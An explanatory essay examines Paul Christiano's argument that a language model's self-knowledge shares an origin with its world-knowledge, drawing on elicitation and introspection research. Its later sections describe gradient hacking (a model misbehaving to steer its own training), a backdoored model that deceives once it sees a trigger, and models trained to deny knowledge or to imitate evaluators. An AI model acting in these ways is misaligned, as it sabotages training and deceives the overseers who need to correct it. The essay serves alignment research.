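# Does a model's knowledge of itself differ in kind from its knowledge of the world, and does introspection need its own solution?

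## What does it mean for a model to know something about itself?

A language model's self-knowledge is any accurate information it has about itself, however it got that information. A chatbot has self-knowledge if it can correctly name the company that made it, or correctly predict that it will abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. Self-knowledge matters to people who have to decide whether a model is safe to use. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that safety tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a model will encounter, and it would be convenient to ask the model how it would behave in the rest.

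How far to trust a model's answers about itself depends partly on where its self-knowledge comes from. In *Mundane solutions to exotic problems* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a model's knowledge of its own parameters has the same origin as its knowledge of the world. He doubted that introspection (self-report that is accurate because it is caused by the state it describes) would need its own solution.

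### How a language model works

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word or piece of a word is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that determine this computation. A large model has billions of them. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. *Activations* are the temporary numbers the model computes while processing one input. A *forward pass* is one run through the model's layers, from input text to output probabilities. Each layer combines the activations it receives with its parameters and passes the result on.

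The *training loss* is the score of error that training adjusts the parameters to reduce. In the first and longest stage of training it measures how badly the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. *Gradient descent* does the adjusting. It works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, and then moves all of them a small step that way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

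where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the size of the step. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to give a finished model some particular behaviour.

Fine-tuning often leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write the adapted layer as h = (W + (α/r)BA)x, where x is the layer's input, h is its output, and W is the frozen table of original weights. B and A are two thin, trainable tables, r is their width (the "rank"), and α is a scaling constant. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter for it holds 8,000.

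A prompt, by contrast, changes only the activations. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a growing role for this temporary kind of learning, which happens when someone queries the model. Anything a model knows with an empty prompt has to come from its parameters.

*Transfer* happens when a model learns an ability because it lowers the loss on some tasks, and can then use it on others. For example, a model trained only to continue encyclopaedia articles can answer some quiz questions, because the same facts help with both.

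### Using a fact and stating it

"The model knows X" can mean that X affects what the model does, or that the model states X when asked. One is true without the other more often than you might expect, even when X is a plain fact about the world.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between what a model knows internally and what it expresses. For a question such as the capital of France, they pair every correct answer ("Paris", "the city of Paris") with every plausible wrong one ("London", "NYC"), and define knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Scores from the model's output probabilities measure the knowledge it expresses, and scores from a simple classifier that reads its activations measure its internal knowledge. On about 1,700 questions and three open models, the internal score was 40% higher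 on average, though the gap was 57% for one model and only 14% for another. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The classifier was trained on a separate set of questions, so it is unlikely to have supplied the facts itself.

Three of the same researchers and two colleagues later found much the same thing without examining the models' internals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) counts a fact as encoded if a model can complete it within the passage it came from, and as known only if the model also answers four differently worded questions about it, two of which ask for the fact backwards. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 Wikipedia facts in the test, but failed to recall 25–33% of the facts unless they could write out intermediate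 reasoning first. Calderon and colleagues suspect that the right prompt would bring out some knowledge that looks reachable only through a model's internals.

More training can also bring it out. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models for correct one-line answers and then tested them on facts that the training questions had not covered. One Llama model's score on a standard set of questions rose from 30% to 46%. Even before this training, the models could usually produce the newly available facts if given 256 attempts per question, so the reward had mostly made existing answers more likely to come up first.

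In these cases a model fails to state information, but training can also make a model deny having it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 500 first-person questions whose answers all suited a user of one gender, and added examples in which the model refused to reveal that gender. No prompt or training example stated it. The model then chose gender-appropriate answers to new questions but, when asked for the user's gender, claimed to have no information.

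Information that a model uses or encodes but does not necessarily state is usually called *latent knowledge*, and getting the model to state it is called *elicitation*. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem using the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans involve tampering with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may "know" about the tampering, in the sense that it needs this information to predict the picture, even though the picture does not reveal it.

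### Four things a model could know about itself

What a model knows about itself can be a public fact about the model, a lasting disposition, a current activation or the value of a parameter. Results about one of these are poor evidence about the others.

Public facts about a model include its name, its maker and the general type of program it is. The model can learn them the same way it learns that Paris is in France, from documents or from training examples written for the purpose. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. The description is true and counts as self-knowledge in the broad sense, but another company's model could give it just as well.

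A model's dispositions are its tendencies, such as whether it flatters, takes risks or writes insecure code. They are stored in the parameters and persist across conversations. A model's statement about its own dispositions may easily draw only on public knowledge, because its training data includes many descriptions of how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to their later behaviour (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Their predictions for capable AI agents in general matched their own behaviour slightly better, at 0.16. One Llama model put its chance of abandoning a correct answer under pressure at 0% for every school subject, but its measured rate varied by subject.

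Current activations last only as long as the input that produces them. One could ask, for example, whether the concept of shouting is active in the model right now. A model could answer such questions well but be ignorant of its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in general, or the reverse.

A model's parameter values are also facts about it, but a forward pass multiplies by these numbers without giving them to the model as input to read. A list of them also wouldn't be much use to anyone who wanted to know how the model behaves, because very different numbers can do the same job. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a small added vector (a list of numbers that shifts the activations) five times for the same task, with a different random start each time, and the five vectors pointed in quite different directions.

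A model's "knowledge of its own parameters" usually means knowledge of what the parameters do, or in other words, of the model's dispositions. Christiano uses the phrase in a more demanding setting, where a model can work out how a change in its parameters would change its behaviour and its loss. The model still needs to know only the effect of the change, and reciting the parameter values would add nothing. Li's *Introspective Interpretability* separates descriptions of a model's behaviour from descriptions of its mechanism, such as which internal features or circuits produced an answer. A model that could name the circuit behind one of its habits would know more than the habit itself, but much less than its parameter values.

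### A model that always picks the cheaper product

In a hypothetical example, a retailer uses an adapter to fine-tune a model on several thousand choices between two products, such as a kettle at £18 and another at £31. The right answer is always the cheaper product, while brand, quality and order vary at random. No training example gives a reason or contains the word "cheaper".

After training, the model picks the £18 kettle. It is a public fact that this is a language model from a certain company, and the model also has a disposition to pick the cheaper product. While it reads the two prices, some of its activations encode the difference between them, and a parameter in the adapter has the value 0.017. If someone asks how it chooses between products, it may say that it takes the cheaper one or that it weighs price, quality and the customer's needs. The second answer is what one would expect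 of a shopping assistant, but it is false here, and the model makes the same kettle choices whichever answer it gives.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this experiment in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each shopper had randomly drawn weights on five attributes, which for a flat included floor area and ceiling height. The weights never appeared in the training examples. In fresh conversations, the model reported how heavily it was weighing each attribute, and its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights implied by its choices. Before fine-tuning, the model's reports correlated at only 0.10.

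Random weights rule out the possibility that a model describes its tastes correctly by making a sensible guess. The invented retailer example lacks this safeguard. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that every model tested put a negative weight on price when choosing between hotel rooms, so an ordinary model that claims to like low prices may be right by guessing. However, the model in the random-weights experiment was playing characters, and it is debatable whether knowing Macbeth's taste in flats is knowing something about oneself. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether introspection produced the accurate reports.

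The cheaper-product habit and the fact that Paris is the capital of France both sit in the model's parameters, and gradient descent on a loss put both of them there. But the training text mostly stated outright that Paris is the capital, while the retailer's examples only showed choices. Fine-tuning may also store the habit in a different form. Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on a single layer of a model to make it choose safe options over risky ones. The adapter learned to push the activations in nearly the same direction whatever the text was, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and the words nearest to that direction included "cautious" and "lowering". A cheaper-product adapter might well add a similar constant push towards low prices, whereas recall of Paris depends on France coming up. This evidence comes from narrow fine-tuning through adapters, and a habit that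 a model picked up over its whole training could look quite different inside.

The model also uses the two differently. To answer a question about trains to the French capital, it has to represent Paris in its activations, where a later step can turn that representation into the word "Paris". To pick the cheaper kettle, it has to represent £18 and £31, but not the sentence "I pick the cheaper product". It could therefore follow the habit perfectly without having a representation of the habit to report. In practice, models do seem able to describe at least simple habits. When Bozoukov and colleagues used a rank-1 adapter in one layer to make a model prefer risky gambles, the model also described itself as risk-seeking, although it was never asked to describe itself in training.

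The contrast is sharpest in reporting. The question about France appears in the training text along with its answer, which anyone can check in an atlas. The sentence "I pick the cheaper product" also appears in the training text, but other people wrote it about their own shopping. To check whether it is true of this model, someone has to run the model on a few hundred pairs of products and count how often it picks the cheaper one. Another round of fine-tuning could teach the model to prefer expensive products, and a sentence it had memorised about preferring cheaper ones would then be wrong. Training a model on geography doesn't change the geography, but teaching a model about itself can change how it behaves. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, the behaviour shifted.

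### Two questions

Does a model's knowledge of itself differ in kind from its knowledge of the world? And does getting a model to state what it knows about itself require its own method? These are separate questions, because a different kind of knowledge would not necessarily need a different kind of method. Christiano answers no to the first and probably not to the second, though he allows that he could be wrong about the second.

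Suppose the model's habit of picking the cheaper product does differ in kind from its knowledge of the world, because the model can act on the habit without representing it. Training the model to answer questions truthfully in general might still teach it to report the habit, if that honesty carries over to questions about itself and it can work out the answer, for instance by imagining two kettles at different prices and noticing which it would pick. In that case, introspection would not need its own method, despite the difference in kind.

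Suppose the two kinds of knowledge do not differ in kind, and a model stores facts about its own habits in its parameters just as it stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Eliciting the facts about its habits could still take special work. A trainer who wants truthful answers about capitals can look up the correct ones. To find the correct answers about the model's own habits, the trainer has to run the model, and may have to do so again after each round of training because training changes the model.

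## Why might one solution serve for both kinds of knowledge?

Christiano wrote *Mundane solutions to exotic problems* in May 2021 to explain an apparent mismatch in his research. He wanted safety methods that would keep working however capable AI systems became, so he studied "exotic" problems, such as a model that reasons about its own training. Yet he expected the solutions to look simple and even boring. His remarks about self-knowledge take up one paragraph of the post and make sense only in the context of this research.

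### A simple method for strange problems

The failures that worry Christiano look exotic because they involve exotic capabilities. For example, a model can't deliberately sabotage its own training unless it understands it. Christiano therefore wants a simple training method that puts whatever capabilities a model has to good use. With such a method, when a model gains a strange and dangerous ability, the same ability immediately becomes available for defence, so nobody has to design the defence in advance.

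A commentary on the post compares a mercenary with a loyal soldier. Someone who hires a mercenary has to worry that he will develop a weapon and stop caring about his pay. A loyal soldier who develops the same weapon will use it for his own side and, if it is dangerous to store, help with that too. The commentator came to see why such loyalty would be enough, but not why Christiano thought it was achievable.

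In the post, Christiano assumes we already have the main part of the solution, a question-answerer, written Q → A, that reflects everything the model knows about the world at every stage of training. How to build one is the open problem behind much of his research.

Christiano applies the assumption to two examples. In one, people have no microscopes but their AI has a working model of the microscopic world, so getting cancer looks like bad luck to them but not to the AI. A hostile AI could build up power over generations through influences that people can't detect, without doing anything overtly bad in the meantime. To catch it, an overseer (whoever or whatever judges the model during training) would apparently need to forecast generations ahead, although training gives feedback within seconds. Christiano replies that the AI's plan already depends on such forecasts, so an answerer that handles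 new questions as well as the AI's own knowledge does could make them too. The other example is gradient hacking, where the relevant knowledge is the model's knowledge of itself.

### Gradient hacking

In ordinary training, a model with parameters θ receives an input x and produces an output y. A scoring rule gives the output a reward r(x, y) that depends only on the model's behaviour. Gradient descent then adjusts θ to raise the expected reward, or equivalently to lower a loss.

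Gradient hacking is a hypothetical failure of this process. The model's behaviour looks harmless, but the scores it receives steer gradient descent in a bad direction until training gets stuck at a poor set of parameters. This could happen even if the scoring rule judged every output perfectly, because the harm comes from the parameters that the scores lead training to.

A model would need extraordinary self-knowledge to do this. It would have to know how changes in its parameters affect its behaviour and its loss, and plan around that over a long stretch of training. This was a thought experiment in 2021. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes failed attempts to build even toy gradient hackers by hand, with the caveat that the failures might reflect a lack of creativity. Christiano uses the example as an extreme case. A method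 that can handle a model with this much self-knowledge can presumably handle models with less.

He proposes letting the answerer set the loss. The trainer asks it what the loss should be for the current parameters, instead of applying a fixed scoring rule. In normal situations the answer is roughly the ordinary score, which is a good estimate of how well the model is doing. But if the model is a gradient hacker, it knows how the ordinary score would throw training off course. By assumption the answerer knows this too, so it can give a different number.

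Christiano explained how this would work in a reply to Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was summarising the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*. Suppose the model knows that certain parameters θ lie on the way to much better parameters θ*, where "better" means that the model would act more as its developers intend. It could block that path by behaving badly whenever its parameters are θ. With invented numbers, the current parameters might have a loss of 2 and θ* a loss of 1, while the bad behaviour gives θ a loss of 3. Gradient descent would then avoid θ, because moving there would increase the loss. An overseer who knows what the model knows would instead assign θ a loss of 1.5, and training would continue through θ to θ*.

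Shah's draft summary of the post described an answerer that assigns a *high* loss when the model tries to hack its gradients. Christiano corrected him, saying that the overseer blocks the attempt by giving θ a low loss and doesn't penalise any model for anything. Shah accepted this, but asked why the overseer shouldn't also penalise the attempt, to make the model less likely to try again. Christiano was less sure that a competitive answerer and a normal training loop would be enough for that. He was reasonably comfortable with the narrower claim that if a model can change its behaviour because it believes the change will make training work worse, a competitive overseer can use the same information to make training work better. But he called the abstractions shaky and expected to come back to them.

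Penalising the attempt probably takes more self-knowledge than blocking it. An overseer can block it by knowing what a given loss at θ would do to the rest of training. To penalise it, the overseer would also need to know that the model behaved badly at θ because of that effect and not through incompetence. Christiano's confidence therefore applies better to the effects of a model's parameters than to the model's motives.

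### What the answerer has to know

Christiano uses *epistemic competitiveness* to mean that an answerer reflects everything the underlying model knows, but the post doesn't define the term precisely. A reader asked for a definition and guessed that the place to look was *ascription universality*, which Christiano had set out earlier in *Towards formalizing universality*.

That definition compares an answerer A with a computation C, such as a neural network together with its training. We can find out what A believes by asking it. C may be unable or unwilling to answer, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of working out its beliefs. For example, we could assume that a chess program is trying to win, and infer from its moves that it expects black to win a certain line of play. We could also look at what a program's output depends on. If it outputs 1 for some number, and would have output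 0 had the number not been prime, then in a sense it knows that the number is prime. A way of ascribing beliefs is reasonable if it leaves the hard work of reaching them to C, and Christiano admits that this is the least formal part of the definition.

He then has to define "better informed". It can't mean being closer to the truth on every question, because even someone who learns a true fact will almost certainly become less accurate about some other claims. So Christiano defines it from the position of an observer. Let 𝔼[X] be the observer's estimate of a quantity X, and let 𝔼¹[X] and 𝔼²[X] be two other estimates of it. Then 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼² if

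𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of estimates. In other words, whatever the observer hears about the two sets of opinions, the observer goes with 𝔼¹. If 𝔼¹ puts the chance of rain at 70% and 𝔼² puts it at 20%, an observer who hears both numbers will say 70%.

An answerer A *epistemically dominates* a computation C if A's stated beliefs dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C. No fixed answerer could dominate every computation, since some computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considers a family of answerers A[C], each ideally only slightly more powerful than its C. The family is *ascription universal* if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. Epistemic competitiveness, as the 2021 post uses it, is a narrower requirement, because the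 answerer has to keep up with only one model and its training.

Christiano warns in *Towards formalizing universality* that the definition of dominance becomes "particularly tricky" when X is related to the behaviour of either system. Suppose, for example, that X is 1 if A's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Any estimate A gives will then be wrong by at least one half. Christiano thinks avoiding such paradoxes of self-reference requires at least a continuity condition, but he isn't sure he has found exactly the right property.

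Ascribing beliefs by dependence also gives odd results for facts about C. The retailer's model from the earlier example picks the £18 kettle, but without its habit of picking the cheaper product it would often have picked the other one. By the test that worked for prime numbers, the model therefore knows about its habit, and every system knows all of its own habits just by having them. Anyone who applies the definition must either accept this, and so require the answerer to report every habit the model has, or give a reason to call the ascription unreasonable.

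*What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, a reader's question, quotes a different definition, on which a system qualifies if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. The reader objects that an automatic streetlight would qualify. If "on" means "it is dark outside", the light already conveys everything one could say the streetlight believes, but nobody would want it as an overseer. The quoted definition describes a kind of openness, which a system can have while knowing very little. To address gradient hacking, Christiano needs an overseer that knows at least as much about the model as the model does.

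Christiano didn't claim that anyone could build such an overseer yet. *Towards formalizing universality* lists some practical candidates, including a debate between AI systems that share weights and activations with the network throughout its training. He considered none of them plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

### The argument in four premises

Christiano imagines someone worrying that a model's knowledge of its own parameters is "qualitatively different" from its knowledge of the world. He doesn't think so, because both come from transfer from the task of getting a low training loss, "combined with a bunch of computation". Set out in full, the argument has these premises:

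1. A model's knowledge of itself comes from transfer on the training loss, plus computation.
2. A model's knowledge of the world comes from transfer on the training loss, plus computation.
3. Two bodies of knowledge with the same origin do not differ in any way that matters for getting the model to state them.
4. If they do not differ in such a way, a method that gets the model to state one will also get it to state the other.

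Christiano asserts only the two claims about origin. The other two are a reconstruction, but without something like them, we couldn't infer anything from the shared origin about which methods work.

He acknowledges that once researchers have an epistemically competitive method, they might find that it doesn't apply to a model's introspective knowledge. In that case they may need "some more exotic solution that talks about introspection per se", though he doubts it. He also thinks it only "more likely than not" that the core difficulty with gradient hacking would be the one that already arises in mundane cases, and he strongly suspects that the final algorithm will look quite different from the one he sketches.

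An answerer that reflects everything a model knows must, by definition, reflect what the model knows about itself. But researchers have to build the answerer by some particular method, which they will probably develop and test on questions about the outside world. It is an open question whether an answerer that passes all of those tests would also reflect the model's self-knowledge. Christiano expects that it would because of the claim about origins.

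### Does a common origin show a common kind?

The premises about origin are easy to accept if read broadly, since training on a loss sets all of a model's parameters and everything the model does afterwards is computation. But everything in the model shares that origin, including its spelling mistakes and its sense of rhythm, so the shared origin can't show that any two things in the model are alike.

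On a narrower reading, the first premise makes the substantial claim that models acquire self-knowledge as a by-product of learning other tasks. Bozoukov and colleagues found some support for this when a model they had trained to prefer risky gambles described itself as risk-seeking, without any training in describing itself. The premise would be weaker if models, however capable at everything else, could describe themselves accurately only after training on correct descriptions of themselves.

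On the narrower reading, even the premise about world-knowledge could be false. When a model reads a train timetable in its prompt, the departure times come from the prompt, and training has given it only the ability to read them. If a model got most of its knowledge of the world this way, but had to get its knowledge of its own habits from its parameters, the two kinds of knowledge would no longer have the same origin in any useful sense.

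The inference from a shared origin to a shared kind of knowledge is much weaker. English speakers learn their vocabulary and the order of adjectives from the same conversations. Most can say what "little" means, but hardly any can state the rule that makes "a little old clock" sound right and "an old little clock" sound wrong, though they follow it every day. A linguist can ask speakers what the word means, but has to work out the rule by asking which of two phrases sounds better. The habit of picking the cheaper kettle looks more like the adjective rule than the meaning of a word.

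Christiano could reply that he doesn't need a general principle about origins. He was answering a worry that self-knowledge might be special, and an ordinary origin removes one reason to think so. Anyone who still expects a difference then has to say what it is. This seems a fair defence of his "I personally doubt it", but it leaves the third premise unproven. One could test that premise by teaching a model a fact and a habit in the same round of training, and checking that it acts on both equally reliably. The premise would be refuted if the model stored the fact in a form it could put into words but the habit only as an influence on its choices, because the common origin would then have produced a difference that matters.

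The fourth premise can fail even if the two kinds of knowledge are alike inside the model, because a method may depend on something outside the model. For example, it may need correct answers to train on, which are harder to get for a model's habits than for capital cities. The premise is more likely to hold for methods that don't need such answers.

The clearest evidence against the fourth premise would be the discovery Christiano describes in his concession, that a method draws out everything a model knows about the world but misses self-knowledge the model demonstrably uses. Nobody can make this discovery until an epistemically competitive method exists. In the meantime, researchers can apply the same imperfect method to both kinds of question and compare how far it falls short on each.

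### From using knowledge to stating it

Much of the appeal of Christiano's plan is the idea that overseers can ask a model for any knowledge it can use against them. This is true by assumption if the answerer is epistemically competitive, but otherwise it doesn't follow. One reason, which Christiano and colleagues gave later, is that a model that reports what a human would believe can have the same training loss as one that honestly reports what it knows.

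The inference is relatively strong for gradient hacking, though. A speaker can follow the rule about adjectives without representing it, but a model that planned around its own training would have to represent something like "bad behaviour at θ will keep training away from θ*" and combine it with beliefs about its overseers and its own goals. Knowledge that a model can combine with other knowledge in this way is much closer to a sentence than a habit is, so there is more reason to expect that some method could put it into words.

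The same reasoning doesn't cover habits a model doesn't know it has. In his newsletter, Shah gave the example of a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous product of two primes. Such a model would behave perfectly throughout training. Shah pointed out that one can't really say it "knows" it will deceive its developers, so an overseer who knows everything the model knows may have no warning either.

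Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, raised a related problem. Suppose a system searches for ways to betray its developers, and training then compresses the results into something like a lookup table. Nobody would ascribe beliefs to a lookup table, so the finished system could count as honest without mentioning the search or its results. Hubinger concluded that the whole training process has to be honest, not only the model it produces.

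Christiano has accepted a limit of this sort. He said that an overseer needs to understand what facts the model "knows", which is less than fully understanding what the model is doing. This seriously limits anyone who hopes to ask models how they would behave in untested settings. An answerer could be fully competitive and still not know that the retailer's model always picks the cheaper kettle, unless having a habit already counts as knowing about it.

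### If nobody can build the answerer

Christiano assumes there is a method that works for knowledge of the world. If no such method exists, his argument doesn't show whether introspection needs a separate one. His two examples, long-range forecasts and the defence against gradient hacking, would also fail together because they depend on the same answerer.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a model by rewarding answers that an evaluator judges correct can't guarantee honesty. It defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. In one example, a model learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, and the engineer's labels it trains on are always right. It could learn to give the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Both policies earn the maximum reward in training, and they give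 different answers only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favour any of the models that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce a model that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that a model can learn, every model that is capable enough to perform optimally in all conditions will imitate the evaluator.

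Friedl and colleagues prove less than their paper's title claims. They rule out only certainty, and only for training that has no preference between equally successful models. A method that examined a model's internals might distinguish an honest model from an imitator, and they suggest interpretability research, which studies those internals, as a source of better feedback. They also assume that the model and its developers use the same variables to describe the world, and they expect harder problems when this assumption fails. The proof is a good reason not to rely on rewarding answers that look right, but it doesn't show that an epistemically competitive answerer is impossible.

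The failure of a general method also wouldn't show that self-knowledge was out of reach. The problem in the theorem comes from the evaluator's blind spots, and an evaluator may have fewer of these about the model than about the world. To find out which kettle the model will pick, the evaluator can run the model. To find out what a certain loss at θ would do to training, it could in principle continue training a copy from θ and look at the result, though this could be extremely expensive. A dedicated method for self-knowledge might therefore succeed where a general one had failed, and it wouldn't need unusual techniques. It would help less with Shah's example, because the evaluator would need the factors of RSA-2048 to see what the model does with them.

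## What would make self-knowledge different in kind?

Christiano's argument depends on the premise that if a model's self-knowledge and its knowledge of the world share an origin, they don't differ in any way that matters for getting the model to state what it knows. To test this premise, we need some idea of what such a difference would be. Self-knowledge could differ from knowledge of the world in where it comes from, who can obtain it, what happens inside the model when it answers, which methods elicit it, or whether stating the knowledge changes it.

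### Five possible differences

Self-knowledge would differ in origin if models picked up facts about the world as a by-product of other learning, but learned about themselves only from examples that describe them. Researchers could show this by training habits into many models and finding that none could describe its habit without such examples. The gambling model that called itself risk-seeking is evidence against the strongest version of this idea.

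A difference in access would mean that a model can find out something about itself more reliably than an outsider with comparable data and computing power. A model has no such advantage with facts about Paris, since any model trained on the same encyclopaedias can name the capital of France equally well. To show this difference, researchers would have to give the outsider a fair chance, including records of the model's past behaviour, and find that the outsider still did worse.

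The model might also use a separate internal mechanism for questions about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich's argument that people have such a mechanism. They say that autistic people do badly on tests of what others believe but can describe their own mental states. They also say that people with schizophrenia reason well about minds in general but sometimes fail to recognise their own actions as theirs. If each ability can fail without the other, they probably depend on separate mechanisms. The equivalent evidence in a model would be that damaging one set of components stops it reporting its own activations but leaves it able to describe another model's, while damaging a different set does the reverse. Finding only one of these effects would be weaker evidence, because the ability that failed might be the harder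 one.

Self-knowledge would differ in elicitation if a method that gets truthful answers about the world failed on questions about the model itself. The method might fail only because it lacks correct answers about the model to train on, so its failure wouldn't show that the model stores the two kinds of knowledge differently.

Finally, self-knowledge can affect the thing it is about. Anyone who thinks "I am thinking" makes the thought true by having it. The encyclopedia also describes a man who tells a prospective lover that he is the kind of person who sends flowers, and at that moment resolves to become one. The evidence for this difference would be reports that become true or false because the model gave them or was trained to give them.

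### Human self-knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have believed that knowing one's own mind differs markedly from knowing the outside world, but they agree little on how. They usually say that self-knowledge is more secure, or that it comes from a method that works only on one's own mind.

Gilbert Ryle thought in 1949 that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of other people at most in degree. On his account, people know more about themselves because they are always present to observe their own behaviour and can overhear their own silent monologues. A model in a new conversation lacks this advantage because it has no record of what it did in earlier ones. If Ryle's account is right and applies to models, an outsider with the logs should know a model's habits better than the model does.

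Ryle's critics say he left out a way of finding out about a mind that works only in one's own case. Alex Byrne calls this "peculiar access" in *Introspection and Evidence*. For example, he finds out about your itch by watching you scratch or noticing your insect bites, but he needs neither to find out about his own.

David Armstrong explained such access as a self-scanning process in the brain, which takes mental states as input and produces representations of them, much as vision produces representations of objects. He accepted that a scanner could in principle be connected to somebody else's mind, so on his view self-knowledge is private only because of how brains are wired. Researchers can already make this kind of connection with models by copying a model's activations and giving them to another program. An Armstrong-style scanner would therefore give a model a different mechanism for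 knowing itself than for knowing the world, but the model would lose its advantage over outsiders once they built a scanner of their own.

Peter Carruthers proposes that we detect our own mental states with the same "mindreading" system we use to detect other people's, and he denies that there is a dedicated inner sense. He thinks the system evolved for social purposes before people turned it on themselves. It interprets sensory evidence using background information. We have more evidence about ourselves, such as inner speech, but the system handles it in the same way.

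Gareth Evans had a different idea, now called transparency. Asked whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world and not the state of your mind. As Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, puts it, one looks outward. Byrne turned this into a rule of inference:

p, therefore I believe that p

Anyone who follows the rule of inferring "I believe that p" from p reaches a true conclusion, because a person can reason from p only by believing it. The inference is still logically invalid, since many things are true that nobody believes. It also doesn't work for other people, because the fact that it is snowing doesn't guarantee that someone else believes it is. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) points out that such a procedure is distinctively first-personal but needs no special introspective faculty. Self-knowledge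 could therefore differ from knowledge of the world in how we access it, even if both rely on the same mechanism.

Transparency fits Christiano's position well for beliefs. If a method gets a model to say truthfully whether there will be a war, the model can say whether it believes there will be one by answering the same question. A standard objection is that considering the question may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Similarly, a model could work out an answer on the spot that played no part in its earlier behaviour.

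Transparency helps much less with habits. The retailer's model can compare two kettles and conclude that the £31 one is better made, but it doesn't learn from this that it always picks the cheaper one.

People have the same trouble. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and then explained their choice. Where a pair was displayed influenced whether people chose it, but the shoppers cited quality. When the experimenters suggested that position had affected them, they denied it. In this and similar studies, participants' explanations closely matched the influences that outside observers guessed. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices with the same everyday theories they apply to others.

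The study resembles the kettle example, and it also tests access, because it compares participants' accounts of themselves with outsiders' accounts of them. But it is evidence only about the causes of choices. Nisbett and Wilson thought people could know their own attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty", and Wilson wrote in 2002 that the original argument had been wrong about conscious responses. The same person could therefore have privileged access to an itch but not to the reason for buying a pair of stockings. Similarly, a model might have special access to its current activations but not to its habits.

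### From training data to privileged access

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection as acquiring knowledge that is "not contained in or derived from training data" and comes instead from internal states. They compare a model to Alice, who sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother while nobody else in the room can tell.

This definition seems to conflict directly with Christiano's claim that self-knowledge comes from training. When the work appeared on an AI safety research forum, a commenter objected that the whole model is in a sense derived from its training data, so any fact about its outputs is too. Nothing could then satisfy the definition if it were read literally. The authors replied that training also involves randomness, such as the parameters' random starting values. But they conceded that someone who knew those values could simulate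 the finished model with an enormous amount of computation.

They therefore relied on a more exact version of the definition, which has two clauses. A model M1 knows a fact F by introspection if:

1. M1 correctly reports F when asked.
2. A stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F.

M2 can learn from the data, but it can't repeat the training run that produced M1. So the definition now depends on whether a capable outsider actually derives a fact from the data, and no longer on whether the fact could be derived. Although its wording is about origin, it is a definition by access, and it is compatible with Christiano's view of where self-knowledge comes from.

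Under these clauses, "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" isn't introspective, because other models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o" probably isn't either, since the name is likely to appear in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" could be introspective, unless the training data included many corrections of the model's sums, because M2 could then draw the same conclusion from them.

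Binder and colleagues couldn't give M2 all of M1's training data, so they gave it examples of M1's behaviour and assumed these were roughly as useful. Their definition of introspection also covers dispositions, including what a model would do in hypothetical situations. Philosophers usually reserve the word for current or very recent mental states, and generally don't think people can introspect their character traits directly.

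Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection that drops the comparison with an outsider. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They meant the definition to fit accounts on which people understand themselves much as they understand others, so an inference from one's own behaviour can count.

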